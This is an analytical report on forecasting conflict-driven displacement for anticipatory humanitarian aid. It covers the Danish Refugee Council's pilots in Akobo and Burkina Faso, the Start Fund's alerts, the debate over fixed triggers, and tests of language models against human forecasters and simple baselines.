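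With a threshold of 10,000 people, the council would have acted in 12 per cent of cases and been right 90 per cent of the time. This sounds much better, but most of the correct choices were decisions to do nothing. Kjærum and Madsen do not say how the 10 per cent of wrong choices divide between false alarms and misses, and the precision depends heavily on that:

| False alarms, share of all cases | Precision | Recall | Accuracy of never acting |
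|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 55% | 78% |
| 5% | 58% | 58% | 88% |
| 10% | 17% | 100% | 98% |

All three rows fit the published figures. In the middle row, an agency that never acted would have been right almost as often as one that followed the model.

Kjærum and Madsen advise against releasing aid on the model's output alone, and want reports from local people to confirm it. Interviews in the Sahel suggest asking people whether they feel free to move around inside and outside their community. When no more than 40 per cent of people in a district said they did, heavy violence often followed within a month. This rule would have been right 81 per cent of the time. But heavy violence was defined as the top quarter of cases, so someone who never gave a warning would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

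### Peace talks in Akobo

The council put the idea into practice in Akobo, a remote county on South Sudan's border with Ethiopia. The Lou Nuer and the Murle have long fought there over cattle raids, abductions and revenge killings. After about a year of calm, clashes between them killed 56 people in four days in December 2022.

The council and local peace committees agreed on a plan in stages, with the cheapest steps first so that an early false alarm would waste little money. After a forecast of 1,000 more displaced people, staff would assess needs and identify the families likely to need help. If people on the outskirts of town felt unsafe or began moving to the centre, the committees would start talks between the communities. If raids and killings then increased and young people disappeared from the markets, a sign that they were mobilising to fight, the council would warn residents and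 bring in relief supplies.

In mid-May 2024, the model forecast that 1,500 people would be displaced over the next three months, according to the Danish Refugee Council's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan* (2025). Violent incidents, restrictions on movement and the recruitment of children by armed groups had also increased. The council paid for talks between the communities and other work to reduce tensions.

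ACLED's *Helping the Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement* reports that 2,800 people were saved from displacement, with savings of €6.60 for every euro spent. Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* reports total savings of up to €600,000.

The talks prevented 2,800 displacements, which is odd because the model had forecast only 1,500. The forecast may have been much too low, or the larger number may cover a longer period or a wider area. If the two savings figures come from the same estimate, the council spent about €91,000 and valued each prevented displacement at about €214. Counting 1,500 people instead of 2,800 would lower the return to about €3.50 per euro spent. Even that return assumes that everyone in the forecast would have fled and that the talks kept all of them at home.

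A comparison with neighbouring counties is somewhat better evidence. Anticipation Hub (2025) reports that the talks contributed significantly to a fall in violence in Akobo, compared with counties that had no such programme, and helped displaced people return sooner. But the council stepped in when violence in Akobo was unusually high, and violence often subsides on its own after a flare-up. In counties without a recent flare-up, violence had less room to fall. The council's head of anticipatory action also co-wrote the briefing.

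*Lessons learned* (Easton-Calabria, 2024) evaluated both of that year's pilots through qualitative research, which can help explain why people stayed or left but cannot establish how many would have fled without the talks. The outcome also does not show whether the forecast was right, because the talks were meant to prevent the displacement.

Less than two years later, almost everyone in and around Akobo town had to leave. On 6 March 2026, South Sudan's army gave people 72 hours to get out before a military operation. More than 200,000 people fled between 7 and 9 March, according to preliminary estimates in the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Escalating Crisis in Akobo County* (2026), and aid workers withdrew. More than 100,000 people crossed into Ethiopia, and Akobo's hospital was among the buildings looted and damaged (Norwegian Refugee Council's *He came home to rubble*).

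Local peace committees have no control over an army, so the flight does not mean that the 2024 talks failed. But it was more than 130 times as large as the one the model forecast in 2024, and had a different cause. The council could learn a good deal by publishing what the model forecast for Akobo in the months before the order. Even 72 hours' notice might have been enough to start sending help to the Ethiopian side of the border if a plan and money had been in place there.

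### Faster aid in Burkina Faso

The main reported result in Burkina Faso was faster aid, with the council's pilot cutting the average response time from 80 days to 40, according to WFP. If that time is counted from when people fled, families still waited more than a month, so this was quicker relief and not anticipatory action in the strict sense. It could still be worthwhile, because the 40 days gained are similar to the head start in the cash trials in Nepal and Bangladesh, where families who were paid sooner ate slightly better for a time.

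It is unclear how much of the gain came from the forecast, because an agency that has already chosen suppliers and trained staff can respond faster to any crisis, even without a forecast. The forecasts are also hard to check because the country's last official count of displaced people predates the pilot.

WFP has since begun testing the AHEAD model in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Sudan, and now uses the model's forecasts in programme planning. It cites the results from Akobo and Burkina Faso to justify the project, so its interest in the model is not independent evidence that those pilots worked.

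### The seven-country programme

The council is now expanding the approach through AHEAD, a programme funded by the Dutch foreign ministry. It runs from April 2024 to December 2027 in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Niger, South Sudan, Uganda and Yemen. According to its project page, the programme is still building its systems, and the first activations are expected in 2026.

No activation appears to have been announced so far. Staff of the Danish Refugee Council and its partners wrote Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* after a meeting in Nairobi in May 2026. It describes the programme's plans in some detail but mentions no activation. The council's *Event Report* (2026) on that meeting says the humanitarian system still has no arrangements for acting on the required scale ahead of conflict. In June, before any results from the seven countries were public, a grant from the Carnegie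 Corporation extended the approach to Nigeria and Colombia for two years (Carnegie Corporation's *Danish Refugee Council* (2026)).

The council's plans depend on the type of conflict. In parts of Ethiopia and South Sudan where communities repeatedly fight each other, it hopes to prevent flight through local peace work. In Myanmar, where it has little chance of preventing displacement, it wants to help people move more safely. It plans to help refugees along the route between South Sudan and Uganda, and to prepare for arrivals in Burkina Faso, Niger and Yemen.

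Everywhere, the council wants two kinds of evidence before it takes the costlier steps. The model picks out districts where it expects an unusually large rise in displacement, and people who live there then report signs such as disrupted markets or more activity by armed groups. Requiring both should reduce false alarms, but it will also cause more misses. Suppose 10 per cent of districts are about to have a surge. The model flags 60 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the quiet districts, so its precision is 25 per cent. Residents report danger in 70 per cent of the districts about to have a surge and 15 per cent of the others. If the two signals err independently, then together they have

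recall = 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%

false-alarm rate = 0.2 × 0.15 = 3%

precision = (0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.03) = 61%

That would greatly improve precision but miss well over half the surges. The real improvement is probably smaller because both signals respond to recent violence and will often be wrong together. Kjærum and Madsen could not measure the improvement because the Sahel interviews and displacement records did not overlap enough.

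The programme could still produce much better evidence than the pilots did. In Burkina Faso, Niger and Yemen, where it is not trying to prevent flight, the council can compare each forecast with the number of people who arrive, if someone counts them. If the model flags ten districts but there is money for only five, the council could choose five at random and compare them with the other five.

### The Start Fund

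Start Network, a group of aid organisations, pays for early aid without requiring a forecast to reach a set threshold. When members expect a crisis, they alert the network's Start Fund. A committee of members assesses whether the warning is credible and usually decides within 72 hours whether to pay. The fund favours help that will be useful even if the crisis is mild, and agencies can return money they do not spend.

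Agencies can still use forecasts when writing an alert. Start Network's *User Guidance Package* (2023) lists more than 50 tools and other resources for anticipating conflict. But local knowledge can be enough. In Burundi, agencies alerted the fund to rising tension on 14 April 2015, 11 days before the ruling party announced that the president would seek a third term. According to Klassen's *A tool for context analysis and scenario planning* (2019), more than 112,000 people had fled the country by 18 May. The alert gave more than a month's notice of a large refugee movement, though an organisation is more likely to publish a success like this than an alert that came to nothing.

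Start Network's *Anticipating Conflict* is the first full review of the fund's early alerts for election violence and conflict displacement. Bond's *Rethinking anticipatory action in conflict situations* (2025) summarises it and concludes that acting before violence peaks is feasible and shows "real promise". The summary mentions gaps in information and possible bias in the committee's judgements. It does not give the number of alerts, the share followed by violence or any comparison with places that received no money, so readers cannot tell how often the experts were right.

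Older figures give a rough idea of how often alerts prove right. When Start Network issued an alert for election violence in Nigeria, it counted seven similar alerts since 2017 (*Alert 300*), which is too few to estimate precision. In the first three years of its early projects, across all types of crisis, 63 per cent of projects reported a crisis that was milder than forecast or did not happen. This figure overstates false alarms, because aid can still be worthwhile in a milder crisis. Around two dozen of the crises never happened, and eight of these were disease outbreaks that the projects may have helped to stop.

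Among people who had decided whether to fund the response to a forecast crisis, 68 per cent felt they were taking a risk by acting on data, but 85 per cent thought the amount of money was appropriate for the risk. People may find it easier to act on an uncertain forecast when the grants are small.

In 2026, Humanitarian Action for Africa, an aid organisation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, used field staff reports, displacement trends and forecasting tools to project that fighting in Mwenga, a territory in South Kivu, would most likely displace between 30,000 and 48,000 people. The Start Fund had also told its members in April to watch the country closely. The fund paid £200,000 (about $268,000) to help around 7,000 people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Partners anticipate the impacts of conflict*. Families were to receive $90 each in cash, health facilities in three places got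 medicines, and 1,000 households got hygiene kits.

But much of this aid responded to displacement that had already happened. The recipients included 1,000 households, of which 511 had already fled, 119 were hosting displaced people and 370 were at risk. Helping displaced households was reasonable, but their large share of the aid makes the grant a weak example of acting before people flee. Anticipation Hub described the project while the aid was still being delivered, so it could not say how many people eventually fled.

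The organisation that made the projection also received some of the money. This is normal for the fund, since the agencies closest to a crisis are the ones that notice it and can help. But it gives them a reason to overestimate displacement, and the network could guard against this by publishing each projection with the number of people later displaced.

### Do fixed triggers suit war?

Start Network argues that agencies will miss chances to act if they insist on fixed triggers in a war. Levine and Gogerty (2025) largely agree in *Twelve ways to take anticipatory action to scale*, which draws on five years of research in the drylands of Africa and the Middle East. A flood interrupts normal life, so forecasters can say when the crisis will start. In a long war there may be no normal period to compare with, and neighbouring districts can need different help at different times. A single national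 trigger would then release money at the wrong time for many of them. Levine and Gogerty want agencies to make plans but change them freely as the situation develops. They cite the Bond article for part of this argument, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

The Red Cross has become more cautious. *Anticipatory Action for Population Movement* (2026), guidance from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), says that displacement rarely follows predictable patterns and tells national societies to focus on being ready. But it still calls triggers agreed in advance the most reliable and accountable way to make fast decisions within the IFRC's emergency fund, even though they can be constraining. It allows national societies to start with low-cost action and do more when field staff confirm the danger, much like the plan in Akobo.

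The federation's triggers can also use signs of hardship, such as a sharp rise in unmet health needs, instead of a forecast of how many people will move. These signs are easier to observe than an armed group's intentions, but they often appear only after people have begun to suffer. The guidance is largely untested. According to the guidance, few operational examples exist, and the evidence will grow once societies carry out their first plans for population movement.

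The main argument for a trigger is that officials without one tend to wait, as donors did in Somalia in 2011. Experts can also misjudge the danger. In early August 2017, three weeks before the mass arrival of Rohingya in Bangladesh, UNHCR rated the risk of an emergency for its operation there as only medium. According to an evaluation that Kjærum and Madsen quote, the operation had little emergency stock and a small team used to a stable population of 34,000 registered refugees.

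The Start Fund's record suggests that a fund can get much of the speed of a trigger without using a formula. It can decide in three days because it has money ready, a deadline for each decision and a culture that tolerates being wrong. This approach may be harder to copy with larger sums, since a committee that can risk £200,000 on a colleague's judgement might want far more certainty before it spends $7 million.

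The 72 hours also start only when someone raises an alert. An agency that fears embarrassment may wait weeks to raise one, and the fund's figures would not show the delay. A fixed threshold would be most useful before an alert. For example, a rule could require the committee to meet within three days of a forecast above an agreed level and record the reasons for its decision, while leaving the experts to decide whether to pay.

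No published comparison shows whether committees or triggers lead to better decisions in war. An automatic payment based only on a displacement forecast seems hard to defend today, because models have a poor record of predicting sudden outbreaks of violence. Triggers are easier to defend when they rely on events anyone can observe, such as an evacuation order or the first thousand people crossing a border.

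Levine and Gogerty also object that in the worst crises there is never enough money for people who already need help, so it can be hard to justify spending it on those who might need it in three months. Better triggers cannot solve this problem.

### The risks of acting early

A forecast of war is more dangerous to share than a forecast of rain because armed groups and governments can react to an agency's preparations. Kjærum and Madsen warn that an armed group might attack its opponents first if it learns of the forecast. Officials may think the agency is encouraging people to leave, or implying that the state cannot protect them. The agency can reduce this suspicion by involving local authorities, but that could be reckless where those authorities are fighting in the war.

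A warning can also harm the people it is meant to help. Families may sell their belongings and flee an attack that never comes. Most of the loss falls on them, so an agency that counts only its own spending will warn too readily. The council's plan for Akobo therefore kept warnings to residents for the last stage, after both the model and local people had signalled danger. But waiting that long means some families will hear too late to leave safely.

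Aid can also influence where people go. Kjærum and Madsen suggest placing food, water, clinics and phone connections along safe routes. If fighting then reaches one of these routes, the supplies could draw people towards it. Stocks can also attract looters. Levine and Gogerty warn that powerful local people may take control of the aid or fight over it, leaving out those with the least influence.

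Under the Red Cross guidance, early action must neither encourage nor deter movement. This is hard to follow literally, because money for transport makes it easier to leave and food at home makes it easier to stay. The council counted it as a success that people in Akobo were better able to stay. That is a benefit if the violence subsides, but if an attack comes, people who stayed because of the aid may be in its path. To detect this harm, an agency would need to know not only how many people fled, but also how many were killed or injured and whether those who wanted to leave could.

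Aid agencies can lower these risks by supporting precautions that people already take. In the council's research in eight conflict-affected countries, households described moving relatives and property before violence arrived, often because of local signs that aid agencies did not track. Many had to sell assets, borrow or eat less to do so. Giving them cash at that point could prevent some of this hardship without the agency having to tell anyone whether to stay or go.

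## What newer AI adds, and what putting a model to use requires

Most systems in operation, including Foresight and UNHCR's early-warning model, apply decision trees to tables of indicators. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work directly from text. By late 2026 the best of them forecast general news events about as well as the best human forecasters. Language models did much worse in published tests on armed conflict, but those tests used old models, and nobody appears to have published a test on forced displacement. A better forecast also has to reach someone who can act on it, and Foresight's developers found this harder than building the model.

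### What language models could add

A table of indicators leaves out most of what people write about a country. ConflictForecast, for example, reduces a month of news to 15 topic shares. A report that a militia leader has refused to put his men under army command slightly raises the share for soldiers, but the data doesn't record the refusal itself. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) describes training a language model to forecast conflict directly from news text, so the model learns which details matter and nobody has to list them beforehand. Language models can also read local newspapers and field reports in many languages soon after they appear, while some of Foresight's indicators are several years old.

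A language model can also estimate the probability of a specific event, such as an evacuation order in a particular county within 30 days. An agency can tie a plan to such an event more easily than to a general risk score.

Planners could also ask for scenarios, such as who would flee and by which road if a ceasefire collapsed. These scenarios depend on conditional forecasts, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists among the remaining challenges for AI. Such forecasts are hard to check because if the ceasefire holds, nobody learns whether the forecast for its collapse was right.

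A well-written scenario can still be badly wrong about a war. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) tested nine model configurations on 90 conversations designed to provoke errors such as denying a genocide. Failure rates ranged from 6 to 47 per cent. When users pressed for "balance" about crimes for which international courts had already assigned responsibility, five of the nine failed at least 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary requests should cause fewer failures, but an agency whose briefing describes a massacre as a clash between two sides could route survivors through territory held by the perpetrators.

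### Tests against skilled humans

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI "bots" and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the best ten bots, combined into a team, against the team of professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better:

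| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is so small that it could easily be chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. An agency would therefore do much worse by averaging every model it could find than by first checking which ones forecast well.

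ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Some of its questions come from ACLED's conflict data. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

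Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made those forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where humans and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

A more important objection for displacement is that models can copy the prediction-market prices supplied with many ForecastBench questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants scored worse than the price they were given and that none reliably beat it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but there is no market on how many people will flee Akobo next month, so an agency's model would have to forecast without one.

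Most tournament questions are also unlike a surge warning. A typical example, according to Metaculus, is how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice on average, for the same reason that a no-change forecast is hard to beat, but it discourages a model from warning of sudden flight. A bot could do very well in these tournaments and still miss most surges.

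### Outcomes the model has already read

Researchers usually test a displacement model by hiding past outcomes from it. This doesn't work with a language model whose training data already includes those outcomes. If someone asks a model trained in 2025 to forecast whether war will break out in Sudan, using only what was known in March 2023, a correct answer may just repeat its training data. Telling the model to ignore information from after the forecast date does not reliably solve the problem, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026).

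Web searches can also reveal outcomes to a model being tested on past questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. But according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of such claims, the result came from two rounds of questions whose outcomes were already known. Leaks affected 1.65 per cent of the search results.

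That is enough to explain the difference. If the system read ten results per question, about 15 per cent of questions would have at least one affected result:

1 − (1 − 0.0165)¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

Knowing the answers to 3 per cent of the questions would improve the average score by about 0.003, equal to the system's lead, though not every leak reveals the answer.

The safest way to test a model is on events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench and Metaculus now do. This is slow for displacement. EconAI counted only 52 new crises in five years, so measuring a model's recall would take several years, and by then newer models would have replaced it. Forecasting for districts instead of countries would produce more cases, though many would belong to the same few wars. Decision trees can be tested without this wait, because anyone can train one on data up to 2022 and then test it on Sudan.

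### Tests on armed conflict

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked GPT-4 whether conflict in five countries would escalate, ease, stay stable or be absent over the next month. GPT-4 was most accurate in Sudan, at 75 per cent, but the precision and recall published for Sudan are exactly what a forecaster would get by giving the same answer every month. In the other four countries, accuracy ranged from 17 per cent in Somalia to 47 per cent in Iran. Adding retrieved information to the prompt didn't raise accuracy in any of the five countries.

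A larger test gave two models only the name of a country and a 30-day period. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked them whether deaths would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level. Of 660 cases in 22 countries, 132 were escalations. The logistic regression in the table used 11 facts about recent violence and did not know which country it was forecasting. The precision and recall figures are calculated from Nemkova's results for three groups of countries:

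| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30% | 59% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 83% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 52% | 0.33 |
| Always warning | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Warning if deaths have just risen by over 30% | 29% | 33% | 0.31 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage relative to their amount of violence. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, though a model given only a country's name and a date can do little else. The more worrying result is that both models got worse when Nemkova added three months of event counts. Llama's F1 score fell to 0.25 and GPT-4o's to 0.17.

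Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave Llama much more information, including 60 days of conflict data and risk scores from two machine-learning models. Llama predicted escalation over the next two weeks in 310 cases from five countries. In the best version, it first identified the main reason for its uncertainty, such as conflicting sources, and then followed an instruction for that problem, such as comparing the sources one by one. This raised the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.38.

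Even so, Llama had learned almost nothing useful. Escalation followed in 21 per cent of cases, so warning every time would have given an F1 score of about 0.35, higher than five of the six versions Nemkova and Indukuri tested. Llama's Brier score was about 0.166 in every version, the same as giving every case a 21 per cent chance of escalation (0.21 × 0.79).

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o both date from 2024, when bots still lost clearly to Metaculus's professional forecasters, so these results are weak evidence about current models. They do show that a language model can easily lose to a very simple rule. A useful test now would be to give one of the best 2026 systems each month's news, record its forecasts for every country, and compare them with those from the logistic regression and Conflictology.

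### What better models can and cannot fix

Better models can largely solve slow reading. They help less with sparse local data, because they can only use what people have written. Nemkova counted 0.29 English-language articles for each recorded conflict event in Myanmar, compared with 63.9 in Israel. Including Burmese-language sources would narrow that gap, but agencies have stopped making some field assessments since 2025, so models have no new data from them.

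Satellite images may replace some of the missing reports. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026) presents case studies of AI applied to unconventional data and cites a study that estimated displacement inside Ukraine by detecting cars in satellite images. That method would work less well in South Sudan, where most people flee on foot. Someone has to check such estimates against a count on the ground before an agency can rely on them.

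Other limits have little to do with the model. There are few past surges to learn from, and nobody can check a forecast where counts of displaced people are years out of date, as in Burkina Faso. A model also can't detect a decision that a commander has not yet made, though it might detect sooner that a public quarrel between two generals has become more dangerous.

### OCHA's review of Foresight

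The *Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), from OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data, set out a way to check models before agencies rely on them. It was needed partly because an agency's mandate, policies or resources may prevent it from acting on a model's output. The review has five steps, and Foresight completed two in the summer of 2020. According to the Partnership on AI (2023), the field had no established standards for documenting or assessing such models.

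Putting a model to use begins with the model card, on which developers describe its purpose, data, accuracy and readiness. In the card for Foresight, the Danish Refugee Council and IBM wrote that the model didn't forecast where in a country people would flee or where they would go, and that this "limits the operational relevance of the model". Asked how much risk of error was tolerable, they answered only that a wrong forecast could lead to too much or too little preparation. They listed possible uses, such as annual planning, but no particular decision that a forecast would change.

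For the technical review, UNHCR's innovation team, which had built Project Jetson, discussed the model with its developers and listed its strengths and weaknesses. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, the team found that the developers understood and documented the model's scope well, and that the model could inform aid at the national level but could not capture sudden displacement.

The third step is an implementation plan, which covers what agencies would do with the forecasts. A specialist in humanitarian ethics then reviews the risks of those actions, and a final report brings the findings together. Foresight did not go through these steps because OCHA classed it as exploratory. An ethicist would have had nothing to review because nobody had defined the actions Foresight would lead to.

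OCHA planned to finish the review once the model was ready for use with partners. No final report on Foresight appears to have followed, although the council has used the model in its planning and published its forecasts every year. The reason for stopping made sense in 2020 but became less convincing as Foresight's influence grew. A forecast can affect which countries donors pay attention to even without a plan to use it that way.

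A typhoon model for the Philippines got through all five steps, and using it led to changes in the model. 510, a data team at the Netherlands Red Cross, built it to predict the share of houses in each municipality that a storm would severely damage. OCHA used the predictions as a trigger. In December 2021, Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes and displaced millions of people, but it strengthened so quickly that the forecasts didn't reach the trigger threshold in time. 510 then began adding more storm track forecasts to the model, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer Review of 510's Typhoon Model and Its Use in the Philippines*.

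The missed storm, rather than the technical review, prompted this change. The reviewers mostly asked for clearer documentation, including how much error was acceptable (Anticipation Hub's *Model Report*). After missing the storm, 510 could turn to other weather forecasts, but a team that fails to predict a military offensive has no similar source to add.

### Getting staff to use a model

Kbah and Gralla (2023), in *Understanding Enablers and Barriers for Deploying AI/ML in Humanitarian Organizations*, studied what helped and hindered the adoption of Foresight. They were surprised that there had been enough data, and concluded that using the model was harder than collecting data or building the model. The council helped adoption by presenting Foresight as an addition to human judgement, not a replacement. The main barriers were the model's inability to predict unprecedented crises and the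 sensitivity of its results. For example, the developers left out people's likely destinations because others could use that information to do harm.

Kbah and Gralla chose to study Foresight because they considered it a success, and they relied on public documents, mostly by the organisations that built it. They would probably have learned more about the barriers by interviewing staff who ignored the forecasts. Public sources also differ on how often Foresight beat the UN planners' figures. Kbah and Gralla report 13 of 17 cases, while the model's developers report 9 of 13.

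The developers, Nair and colleagues, similarly write that building a model is secondary to applying it. They say an organisation must first decide who will use the forecasts, when and where. It then needs policies that encourage their use, and staff who understand what the model can't do. In interviews at 13 field offices, staff asked for simple products with their limits clearly stated.

Users also preferred to see errors as percentages, so the developers presented them that way. This made the forecasts easier to understand but made the worst misses, such as Ukraine in 2022, look smaller. Showing the number of people beside the percentage would have met the same need without hiding the size of the miss.

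By 2023 Foresight had about 100 users a month, some of them outside the Danish Refugee Council, which had more than 9,000 staff. Foresight had informed yearly planning in seven of the council's country operations, where panels of experts discuss likely scenarios and estimate the staff and money needed. This is better evidence of use than a count of downloads, but Nair and colleagues don't describe a budget or staffing decision that would have been different without the forecast. Recording each panel's estimates before and after it saw the forecast would show whether the forecast changed them.

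Language models would make reviews like OCHA's harder to keep up to date. Agencies would mostly rent these models from companies that replace them often, and a new version can give different answers to the same prompt. A model card would soon be out of date, and the agency could not list the training data because the companies rarely disclose it. An agency could instead review the whole procedure, including the prompt, the news sources and the person who checks the result. It would then need to keep every forecast with its date and model version, and test the old and new versions on the same questions before switching.
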